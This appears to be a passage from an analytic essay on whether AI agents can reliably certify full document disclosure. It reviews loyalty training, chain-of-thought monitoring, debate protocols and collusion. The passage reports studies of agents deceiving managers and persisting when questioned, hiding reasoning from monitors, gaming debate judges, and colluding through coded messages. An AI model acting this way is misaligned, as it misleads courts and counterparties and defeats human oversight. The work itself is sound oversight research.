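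The training cut leakage from 58% to 19% in Qwen3-4B, from 37% to 6% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 57% to 13% in Marin-8B, and all three models also got better at their tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the leakage, and its scores correlated fairly well (0.78) with those of four human raters. Larger commercial models already had low leakage without this training, at 11% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19% for GPT-5.5.

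The trained agents learned to leave facts out but rarely said anything false. The researchers sampled 500 replies from each model before and after training, had a judge flag false or misleading statements, and checked the flags by hand. At most 3.1% of replies contained such a statement, and training changed that rate little. Omitting facts without lying is good conduct in a negotiator, but Firm B would find this kind of concealment the hardest to notice because there is no false statement to catch.

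The mistakes that the trained agents still made show the conflict with a certificate most clearly. Typically, an agent answered a legitimate request and then added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. *Loyal Agents* treats this as a failure, but under a duty to disclose it is often right, because Firm B cannot ask for a memo it has never heard of. The reward also discourages replies that let an opponent work out what is missing, so Firm B's agent would have fewer clues.

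The researchers acknowledge this limit. They hold that mandatory disclosure takes precedence over loyalty, and they left out any scenario that involves it, such as an applicant's duty to report earlier visa refusals. They call for a separate test set of facts that an agent must disclose. Until one exists, nobody knows whether loyalty training also makes agents withhold facts when the other side is entitled to an answer. The learned discretion did carry over to an opposing model that was not used in training, with Qwen3-4B keeping about 87% of its improvement and Llama-3.1-8B about 83%.

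They also suggest that the software around an agent could enforce mandatory disclosure, whatever the agent has learned. Human professions sometimes work this way. In finance, according to *ContextAdapt* (2026), anti-money-laundering rules limit confidentiality through a fixed threshold for suspicious transactions, which leaves little to case-by-case judgement. Firm A's software could likewise send every record that the search marks as relevant, without letting the negotiating agent reconsider. This works only if a different agent does the marking, because otherwise the negotiating agent could withhold a record by not marking it.

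### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If Firm A's agent decided to hide the memo, the decision might appear in its chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working in future.

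*Trilemma* suggests that a monitor looking for agents that admit in their reasoning to lying would miss many false claims, because agents often persuade themselves that they are not lying. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. The other 21 did not, although each had earlier read the fact that contradicted it. In 18 of the 20 cases with an acknowledgement, the agent argued its doubt away before sending the message, and in 12 of those it ended up treating the claim as true. Adding the instruction never to lie raised the number of unacknowledged false claims from 9 to 16 in 100 agents. The difference is small, but it suggests that agents respond to the instruction by not questioning their false claims instead of by not making them.

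Newer models give monitors less to read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, finds that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

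According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recognising that a memo would hurt Firm A is surely easier than that, so an agent could do it without any sign in its written reasoning. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

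OpenAI's own results are mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the newsletter Transformer reports that OpenAI also found Astra much harder to monitor and able to keep incriminating information out of its visible reasoning. If Astra is harder to monitor, fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

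An agent may also leave things out when no interests conflict. If Firm A's agent cannot open a folder of scanned letters and doesn't mention it, the agent may certify records it never read. That omission could undermine the certificate as much as deliberate concealment, and a monitor looking for a plan to conceal something would find none.

Firm B would have trouble using Firm A's reasoning logs even if they were reliable. Taraz and colleagues could not see the raw reasoning of the commercial models they tested, because the companies do not release it. The logs of an agent that has read all 100,000 of Firm A's records would also contain legal advice and trade secrets, which Firm A is entitled to keep from Firm B.

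### What a duty to disclose might change

In all four experiments, the agents kept secrets that they were broadly free to keep. A buyer does not have to reveal its demand forecast or its price limit, and Alice's agent had good reason to protect her. None of the researchers told an agent that the other side was entitled to a document and that a false statement would bring a penalty. We therefore cannot infer from these results how often an agent would sign a false certificate.

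A duty to disclose could improve agents' behaviour a good deal. In *Trilemma*, changing the instructions cut disclosure of the secret from 71% to 1%, so agents do respond strongly to being told what to reveal. An equally clear instruction to disclose might work as well. The instruction never to lie did little, which suggests that "send every record that mentions the debt" would work better than "be honest". But agents might disclose less when the stakes are higher. Firm A's agent might be protecting it from bankruptcy, whereas Alice's was protecting her from an unpleasant colleague.

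The experiments also measured whether an agent revealed one or two facts in conversation, while Firm A's agent has to handle 1,000 relevant records correctly. If 50 of them are damaging and the agent withholds each with an independent probability of just 1%, the chance that it discloses all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The omissions would probably not be independent, since an agent inclined to protect Firm A would tend to hide related records together. Even so, an omission rate that looks excellent in a benchmark could leave many certificates false.

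A better test would give an agent a mix of damaging and harmless records, all relevant and equally easy to find, and tell it that it must disclose them all. If it disclosed 95% of the harmless records and 85% of the damaging ones, poor search could not explain the gap. Researchers would need to disguise the test well, because Taraz and colleagues found that some models showed considerable awareness of being evaluated, though this did not stop them from deceiving.

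### Giving the attestation to a separate agent

Firm A could have one agent argue its case and another, with no stake in the outcome, check the excluded pool and write the attestation. The best evidence for this is a control in *Trilemma*, where the same models that misled people when they had a motive mostly behaved straightforwardly without one. When Alice had no reason to avoid Bob, her agent usually asked the colleague to move the clashing meeting and took the task.

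People also seem willing to confide in a neutral model. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. Once a pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised agreement, which took effect only if both accepted. Pairs adopted the proposal 87% of the time. But the participants chose what to tell the model, and nobody checked whether they had told it everything. They also had less to fear than Firm A, since the original deal stood unless both agreed to change it. Firm A's memo could hurt it until the dispute is over, so an attesting agent would need access to the records themselves, not just what Firm A chose to tell it.

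The agent's instructions and training would also have to be independent. If Firm A writes the prompt, it can include the kind of confidentiality instruction that made deception more common in *Trilemma*. A rule requiring each side to disclose its prompts, like the one in the Cerebras case, would let Firm B check for such an instruction, but it would not show whether the developer had trained the model to be loyal.

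A harder problem is that the attesting agent must read Firm A's files. The agents in *Trilemma* worked out from Alice's private messages that she wanted to be kept away from Bob, and 135 of 140 adopted this as their goal without being told to. An agent that reads 99,050 of Firm A's excluded records will learn what Firm A fears and hopes for, and might start to protect it in the same way. One precaution is to show the agent one record at a time, with only the relevance standard, and to clear its memory between records. The agent would then have less chance to take Firm A's side, but it would also miss records whose relevance is clear only when read with others, such as an innocuous payment that matters because of the debt memo.

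## Whether opposing agents expose each other's omissions

An attesting agent may come to side with Firm A, but Firm B's agent has no such reason to be lenient. AI safety researchers have studied a related idea called debate for years, in which two AI systems of similar ability argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. They hope each system will expose the other's errors, so the judge can reach a correct answer it could not have worked out alone.

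### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. One system gives an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims. Its opponent attacks the claim that looks weakest, and the first system defends that claim by breaking it down further. They repeat this until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a human judge to settle.

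Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a dispute over a large change to a computer program. A reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes a step that relies on a software library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A human judge can quickly check which version is running without understanding the rest of the program. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge has to inspect very little of a debate's transcript, even for complex questions.

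This method looks well suited to testing a certificate of full disclosure, because one relevant omission refutes the certificate. For example, Firm B's agent might say that the other firm left out the March memo about the debt. The judge then reads the memo and decides whether it meets the relevance standard. If Firm B's agent can't name a record that meets the standard, the certificate stands.

This means an unchallenged certificate is only as reliable as the agent that could have challenged it. Firm B's agent must be both able and motivated to find the memo.

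### What the challenger needs

Language models are bad at noticing that something is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. The researchers removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. They then measured how reliably a model scored the flawed note below an intact copy, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight ways of setting up the model as a judge, scores were 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in earlier models tested on poems, number sequences and code, although simple rules would have solved its tasks.

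Rewording the question did not fix this. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones.

Firm B's agent should therefore list the records that ought to exist, such as monthly board minutes and every attachment mentioned in an email, and look for each of them, rather than simply ask itself whether anything is missing. But Fox and colleagues' models could build their list from a full transcript, while Firm B's agent has only the 950 disclosed records and whatever its own side knows. Both methods also failed when the note restated the missing fact somewhere else. Similarly, an agent looking for evidence of the debt might accept an email that summarises it, even though the memo is missing.

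An AI agent can be cross-examined through saved copies of itself, which is impossible with a human witness. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a rule under which the organisers save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute. Firm B's agent could ask several copies of Firm A's agent, separately, which papers the directors had at their March meeting. If Firm A's agent had improvised an explanation for a missing paper, its copies might improvise different ones. This would not help against an agent that consistently declines to answer.

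Developers can train a challenger to try to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic that argues the solution is wrong. A weaker model judged, and the critic gained whatever reward the solver lost. A solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

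But the critic learned to fool the judge too. Until the researchers limited its word count, it won almost every debate by writing at length. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that it also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. A challenger trained this way would probably raise many false alarms about Firm A's disclosure. The judge could dismiss each one by reading the private record in question, but Firm A would have to reveal that record every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, which colluding agents would not do.

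### When neither side can locate the flaw

The original theory of debate assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found what they call the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when debaters lack that power. A dishonest debater can often construct a long argument that both sides know must contain an error, though neither can find it.

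Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater wants to show that the number has no prime factors. It picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't reliably tell which, because that would let it factor the number. It can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about a valid proof, and the judge has trouble telling the two situations apart because every step in the valid proof is correct and so is almost every step in the flawed one.

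This could happen with a certificate. Suppose an email shows that the debt memo exists, but Firm A's search missed it and nobody knows where it is. Firm A's agent divides the excluded pool into 991 batches of about 100 records and claims that each batch contains nothing relevant. If Firm B's agent can have only one batch opened, 990 times out of 991 it will find nothing, the same result it would get if the certificate were true.

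One solution, from 2024, is called doubly-efficient debate because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs an impractical amount of computation. As Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe it in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, one debater goes through a computation step by step and states how likely each result is. The opponent can accept a step or stop the debate there, and the judge then tests only that step. If the opponent never objects, the first debater wins. An honest debater can always win efficiently, but only because the whole argument has to be written out. For the change to a computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a significant sacrifice.

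The sacrifice is much smaller for a pool of documents. The full argument that nothing relevant is missing needs only one line for each of the 99,050 excluded records, and an AI reviewer has already made a decision about each of them. Firm B's agent could read every line, and the judge would need to look only at the records the agent challenged. The real obstacle is that Firm A is entitled to keep most of these records private. If line 48,112 describes a record as a routine invoice, Firm B's agent can't tell whether that is true without reading the record.

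### Estimating instead of pointing

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025, keeps the shortcut of examining only part of an argument. As Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or correct. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can decide directly.

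In each round, the judge checks whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. The prover gains points if they are wrong in the direction it named, and loses points otherwise. The number of points at stake in round k is proportional to rᵏ, where r is greater than 2, so each round outweighs all the earlier ones combined. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's.

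The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. In the example of the lost memo, it could estimate that each batch has a 990 in 991 chance of being clean. Firm A's agent doesn't know where the memo is either, so it can't tell which estimate is wrong, and its guesses are no better than chance. A dishonest prover can expect a score of about zero, which is lower than the score an honest one can guarantee itself.

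This guarantee for honest provers assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities do not change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of an argument in which someone who is 90% sure of each subclaim should be about 95% sure of the main claim. This can happen when the subclaims are separate pieces of evidence and the conclusion holds even if a few are wrong. If the argument is not stable, a dishonest prover still cannot benefit, but an honest one may lose. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the first version's definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

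A certificate of full disclosure is about as unstable as an argument can be, because one false subclaim overturns it. Suppose the estimator is 99.99% sure that each excluded record is irrelevant, and treats the records as independent. The probability that all of them are irrelevant is then

0.9999^99,050 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 20,000. For the estimator to be 95% sure of the whole certificate, its doubt about each record would have to be below about 1 in 1.9 million. Few judgements of relevance are that certain, so Firm A's agent could lose this debate after a perfect search.

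Barnes made a similar objection in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. She argued that the protocol does not solve the original examples, and that its stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving agreed about the practical problem and hoped for more experiments with people.

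*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and states which are true. If the challenger shows that the conclusion depends too much on individual subclaims, the prover loses. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that one. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average.

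Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and the prover says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, the prover must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A random pick from the supposedly favourable two thirds therefore exposes a false statement with a probability of at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

The inverse of this probability, which Li and colleagues call ρ, measures how sensitive the argument is. Here it is 4. If the debate goes down d levels, the challenger catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but the challenger still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie in one run of the debate.

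When a conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, which for Firm A's certificate is 99,050. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats the judge as a black box that only answers questions. Their bound implies that a checker would need at least 0.9 × 99,050, or about 89,000, judgements to be right 95% of the time, whether or not Firm A had left out a record.

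The certificate would be much easier to check if Firm A's agent claimed only that the excluded pool contains no more than 50 relevant records. If that claim were false, at least 51 records would be relevant, so a random pick would find one with a probability of at least 51 in 99,050. That brings ρ down to about 1,942. A human judge would still have a lot to check, but the reduction is a good reason to have agents certify a limit on omissions rather than that there are none.

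### What happened in experiments

The theory describes ideal players. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train real models to play prover-estimator debate. They used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for both roles, and later versions with 3 and 8 billion. The models debated answers to reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and stronger commercial models decided whether the final subclaims were true. The researchers trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for finding the estimator's mistakes.

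The models learned almost nothing. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate it gave every subclaim a probability close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage. The prover barely changed, and its subclaims were often unrelated to the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the protocol, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. They argue that scale is not the only problem, but their largest model was still small, so it is hard to tell whether they are right.

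Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Before and after the debate, judges chose the statement they believed. The experiments included 507 people in total, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic. The AI judges in the table had no beliefs planted in their instructions.

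| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, their accuracy did not improve.

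The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve. When the researchers planted true beliefs in half of the AI judges and false ones in the other half, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. *When does debate help a weak judge?* finds that debate helps sufficiently capable AI judges with code, logic and mathematics. Some of the judges it did not help summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it.

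A judge who is right 58% of the time would be useless for certifying anything. But deciding whether one memo concerns the joint venture's debts should be much easier than deciding which of two experts on mirror life is right. These results matter more for disputes that a single record can't settle, such as whether a search was thorough enough.

Agents can also try to resolve a disagreement together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with standard debate on 620 difficult questions where two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the debate, each model defended its first answer throughout. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and each could adopt the other's answer. Weaker models acting as judges were right 62.1% of the time with cooperation, 49.2%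 with debate, and 57.0% when they just read the two models' independent arguments, so debate did worse than no interaction. With stronger judges, however, debate did slightly better than cooperation.

The cooperative version has a serious drawback for certificates. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. Given that judge's overall accuracy, roughly a third of the models' agreed answers must have been wrong. Jiang and colleagues call a wrong agreement an "agreement trap". A joint certificate is also an agreement between two agents, so a judge that accepts almost every agreement would add little protection. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are generally honest, which opposing firms cannot take for granted.

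### Records that only one side has seen

A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's account asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and its opponent does not. Irving replied that the protocol assumes the two have similar abilities and knowledge. If the opponent can see the prover's reasoning or the material it works from, the prover should not be able to hide much. Without some guarantee that "B knows what A knows," the argument fails. Firm B's agent has seen only what Firm A disclosed, so the two firms do not meet this condition.

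*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows that a judge can be much less accurate when the two sides cannot see each other's evidence. The judge in the model wants to favour whichever side has more genuine evidence. If each side can see what evidence the other could produce, the judge's error can fall faster than any power of the ratio between the two amounts. If the evidence is private, the best general guarantee is that error falls in proportion as the ratio rises, so a ratio ten times larger makes the error only about ten times smaller. The model concerns which side has more evidence to show, and does not require either side to show everything.

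Most experiments on debate have not tested whether an agent can expose an omission when only its opponent has the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two agents accuse different suspects in a crime story, and both have the same fixed pool of evidence. Other researchers have hidden a text from the judge but let both debaters read it. Those results are useful for disputes over records that both firms can access, but they provide little evidence about disputes over a memo that only one firm can see.

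Giving Firm B's agent access to the excluded pool would fix this but sacrifice Firm A's privacy, and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that debate cannot in general keep such evidence secret. Holland and colleagues show that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true facts the judge hears.

The strength of the evidence from an unchallenged certificate therefore depends on what the challenger could have found. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Firm A has left out an important record. If Firm B's agent would find such a record 90% of the time and always report it, its failure to object lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would find the record only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%. If the record is a memo that only Firm A has seen and no other record mentions, the chance stays at 20%.

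## When both sides gain from silence

Firm B's agent might find a record that Firm A left out and still not report it. If Firm B is also hiding something, it may not want anyone to look closely at either half of the certificate. Both firms may then want the certificate left unchallenged, even though their dispute over who owes what would otherwise give each a reason to attack the other's half.

### Why opponents might stay silent

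The simplest reason is that both principals want to hide the same thing from somebody else. Perhaps the joint venture paid suppliers in cash and kept the payments off its tax returns. Records of those payments bear on who owes what, but documents filed in court can reach the tax authority, so both firms would rather leave them out. The certificate then deceives only outsiders, such as the court, the tax authority or a bank that lent to the venture. (If no outsider relied on it, the firms' silence would amount to a private settlement.)

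The agents could also cooperate against their own principals. Suppose a developer rewards its agents for each certificate they complete. Every question about a missing attachment then delays the reward for both agents, so training could teach them not to ask. Firm B would want its agent to ask, but it might never learn that an attachment was missing.

Agents that run on the same model may also miss the same records unintentionally. If the model takes "records about losses" to exclude forecasts, Firm A's agent will leave the forecasts out and Firm B's agent will not notice. This isn't collusion, because neither agent has detected an omission. But Firm B believes an independent agent has checked Firm A's work, when in effect the same agent has checked it twice. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because any omission that one copy exposes is a mistake by another copy of its product.

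These situations can look identical from outside because in each of them neither side asks. Economists usually model collusion as an agreement to misreport what a check has found. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a second type, in which the person under supervision pays the supervisor to stop looking. An agent that has stopped looking can truthfully attest that it found no reason to object. They show that an employer can ignore this type of deal if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. AI lowers the cost of reading, but Firm B's agent has no access to Firm A's excluded pool.

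### A truce between two firms

Suppose Firm A is hiding the debt memo, and Firm B is hiding emails that show it overcharged the venture. Each knows enough about the other's secret to expose it, and each secret is worth 10 to the firm that keeps it. If Firm B exposes the memo, Firm A loses 10, but Firm B gains only 6 because the other 4 goes to the venture's bank. Firm A now has nothing left to protect, so it exposes the emails, which costs Firm B 10. Firm B ends up with

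6 − 10 = −4

and so does Firm A, which lost 10 and then gained 6. Both would have done better to say nothing.

The bank's share makes the truce profitable. If exposure only moved 10 from one firm to the other, the firms would gain nothing from joint silence, which fits Ravindran and Cui's finding that the truth comes out when interests are directly opposed. An outsider's stake in the truth is a good reason to want a certificate, but it also gives the two sides a reason to collude.

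The truce holds only if the two secrets are of similar value. If the exposer gains 60% of what the other side loses, a Firm B with a secret worth 10 will expose any secret of Firm A's worth more than about 16.7. The truce also depends on Firm B expecting retaliation. If it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 60%, exposing the memo is worth the risk.

A court could try to break the truce by paying a bounty, b, to whichever side first exposes an omission by the other. Assume for now that the court does not punish that side for its own omissions. Firm B will expose the memo if

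6 + b − 10 > 0

so the bounty has to be above 4.

A bounty that is too generous invites fraud. Let P be the penalty for a side that the court finds has hidden a record. The firms could agree that Firm A will leave out a harmless record and Firm B will "discover" it. Nothing of value comes out, Firm B collects b, Firm A pays P, and they share the difference. This scheme is profitable whenever b is greater than P, so a workable bounty must satisfy

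4 < b ≤ P

If the penalty is 4 or less, no such bounty exists. A bounty paid out of the penalty always stays within the upper limit. The limit applies to each record separately, so a court that imposes smaller penalties for trivial omissions must also pay smaller bounties for finding them.

### Repeated dealings and side payments

The bounty has to be larger if the firms expect to meet again. Suppose that after each dispute there is a probability δ of another like it, and that once the truce breaks, both firms disclose everything in later disputes. Each then loses 10 and gains 6 every time, so it is 4 worse off per dispute than under the truce. Breaking the truce pays only if

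b − 4 > 4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … = 4δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to b > 4 / (1 − δ). If another dispute is 50% likely, the bounty must exceed 8. If it is 90% likely, the bounty must exceed 40, which is four times what the secret is worth, and the penalty must be at least as large.

Two firms ending a joint venture may never meet again, but agents from the same two AI developers could face each other in thousands of disputes. If the developers train their agents on the results, the agents could learn to stay silent about each other's omissions, even though neither firm has a long-term reason to.

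Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, explains why long relationships are risky for anyone who relies on inspection. In one example, an inspector samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and reports to the employer. If the employer can see all payments between them, a fixed wage keeps the inspector honest, because lying would earn the inspector nothing. But if the worker and inspector can make hidden transfers, they will send whichever report earns them the most together and split the proceeds. In the extreme case, where the employer sees only the report and the delivery, the inspector is useless.

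Tirole expects most hidden transfers to be favours rather than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen at a Paris accounting agency and in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers. Long relationships make favours easier to return, which in Tirole's view helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Opposing agents can return favours especially easily because each inspects the other. Firm B's agent can overlook one gap if Firm A's agent overlooks another.

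Side payments make bounties much weaker. Suppose the firms can make secret, binding deals at no cost. If Firm B exposes the memo and Firm A retaliates, their combined result is

(6 + b − 10) + (6 − 10 − P) = b − P − 8

The bounty can't exceed the penalty without inviting staged exposures, so this total is never better than −8. Firm A can therefore always afford to pay Firm B more for its silence than Firm B would gain by speaking. If the parties can trade freely in secret, a bounty low enough to avoid staged exposures can't stop them from agreeing to stay silent.

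Fortunately, secret deals are rarely easy to make or enforce, because a court will not enforce a promise to deceive it and neither firm knows exactly what its silence is worth to the other. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, work out which contracts are collusion-proof when people can make side deals but have private information. In Mookherjee et al.'s (2020) model, an expert colludes with the person under assessment, and private information is the only obstacle to a deal. For example, Firm A might refuse to pay for silence because it suspects that Firm B is bluffing about the memo.

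AI agents might remove some of these obstacles. DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional commitment devices could enforce an agreement to hide records as well as one to disclose them.

### Experiments on collusion between AI agents

These arguments concern what agents would gain from colluding. The experiments published in 2026 test whether they do collude, but most used agents on the same team.

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents collude without being told to. Teams of agents divided up work, such as a list of software tasks, to get the best result for the whole team. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and no reason to misuse it, and compared the results with runs that had no such channel. They tested each of 19 models on ten versions of the task. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to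 5.

The private channel raised the average rating by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), but it did not reliably help the pair do better than their teammates. Their average advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), and it rose for 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. Some of the apparent collusion may have been ordinary teamwork. In one example, an agent tells its partner which task it wants and suggests they avoid duplicating work.

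When the researchers instructed the pair to maximise their own joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. This suggests that principals who tell their agents to collude are currently a bigger danger than agents that collude without being told to. In a follow-up with 50 versions of the task, uninstructed GPT-4.1-mini agents did gain a significant advantage, but Nakamura and colleagues had picked that model because its first result was large.

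In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared deception by single agents and teams of three across seven open-weight models. In their simulation, agents managing a company's investments receive a confidential tip about a merger. They decide whether to trade on it, report their reasons to a manager, and then answer a direct question about whether they knew of the merger in advance. No prompt tells them to use the tip or hide it.

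| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Gave a deceptive report, if they traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when questioned, if they gave a deceptive report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams deceived the manager twice as often as agents working alone, but nearly all of the difference arose because teams made more improper trades. Once an agent had made an improper trade, it was very likely to lie whether or not it had teammates. The direct question had almost no effect. In the experiments by Taraz and colleagues, direct questions sometimes got agents to reveal a secret, but those agents had not already filed a false report. An agent may therefore be more likely to admit an omission if someone asks before it signs anything.

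Onyame and colleagues then tried to train the deception away. They first trained the models on general examples of honesty that did not involve trading. A small model, also trained for honesty, then guided each model's replies word by word. Deception that survived questioning fell from 62% of all team runs to 30% after the first step and 15% after the second. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

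These are large improvements, and they carried over to a situation the training had not covered. But 15% is still far too high for agents that certify anything. When the simulated company's survival was at stake, 28% of team runs still ended in sustained deception, down from 87% before training. Training an agent not to lie also does little to prevent a truce in which the agents avoid questioning each other, because neither has to lie.

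### Detecting collusion

A court could have a monitor read the messages between the two agents, but this worked badly in a simulated market in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026). The experiment ran ten markets under each of five conditions, with three sellers and three buyers in each market. In some conditions, two sellers had a prearranged code. When the monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, read only the messages of the seller who sent the code, it reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it reported collusion in 9 of the 10 markets that had none, but in only 6 of the 10 where the sellers relied on the code alone.

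Denamganaï instead examines how the recipient uses a message. The test rewrites a logged message in different words with the same meaning and checks whether the recipient acts differently. It then repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has the same public information but not the recipient's private instructions or notes. Only a recipient that knows the code should react to a change of wording alone. The score is the recipient's reaction minus the outsider's, each measured from 0 to 1. It was between 0.48 and 0.59 when the agents used a code, and between −0.10 and −0.01 when they didn't.

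The test has important limits. Denamganaï scripted the sender's messages, and the colluding agents did not know about the test. The outsider was a copy of the same model, so it might know a convention that both agents had learned in training, and the test could miss that convention. The test also scored about zero when two sellers colluded only because they shared a reward. Two firms in a truce are in much the same position, because each has its own reason to stay silent and needs no code.

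Putting an outside agent in an agent's place could still help detect silence. A court could give an agent from another developer the 950 records that Firm A disclosed and the instructions and background that Firm B gave its own agent. If the outside agent asked about the missing board minutes and Firm B's agent had not, Firm B would need to explain the difference. Nobody appears to have tried this.

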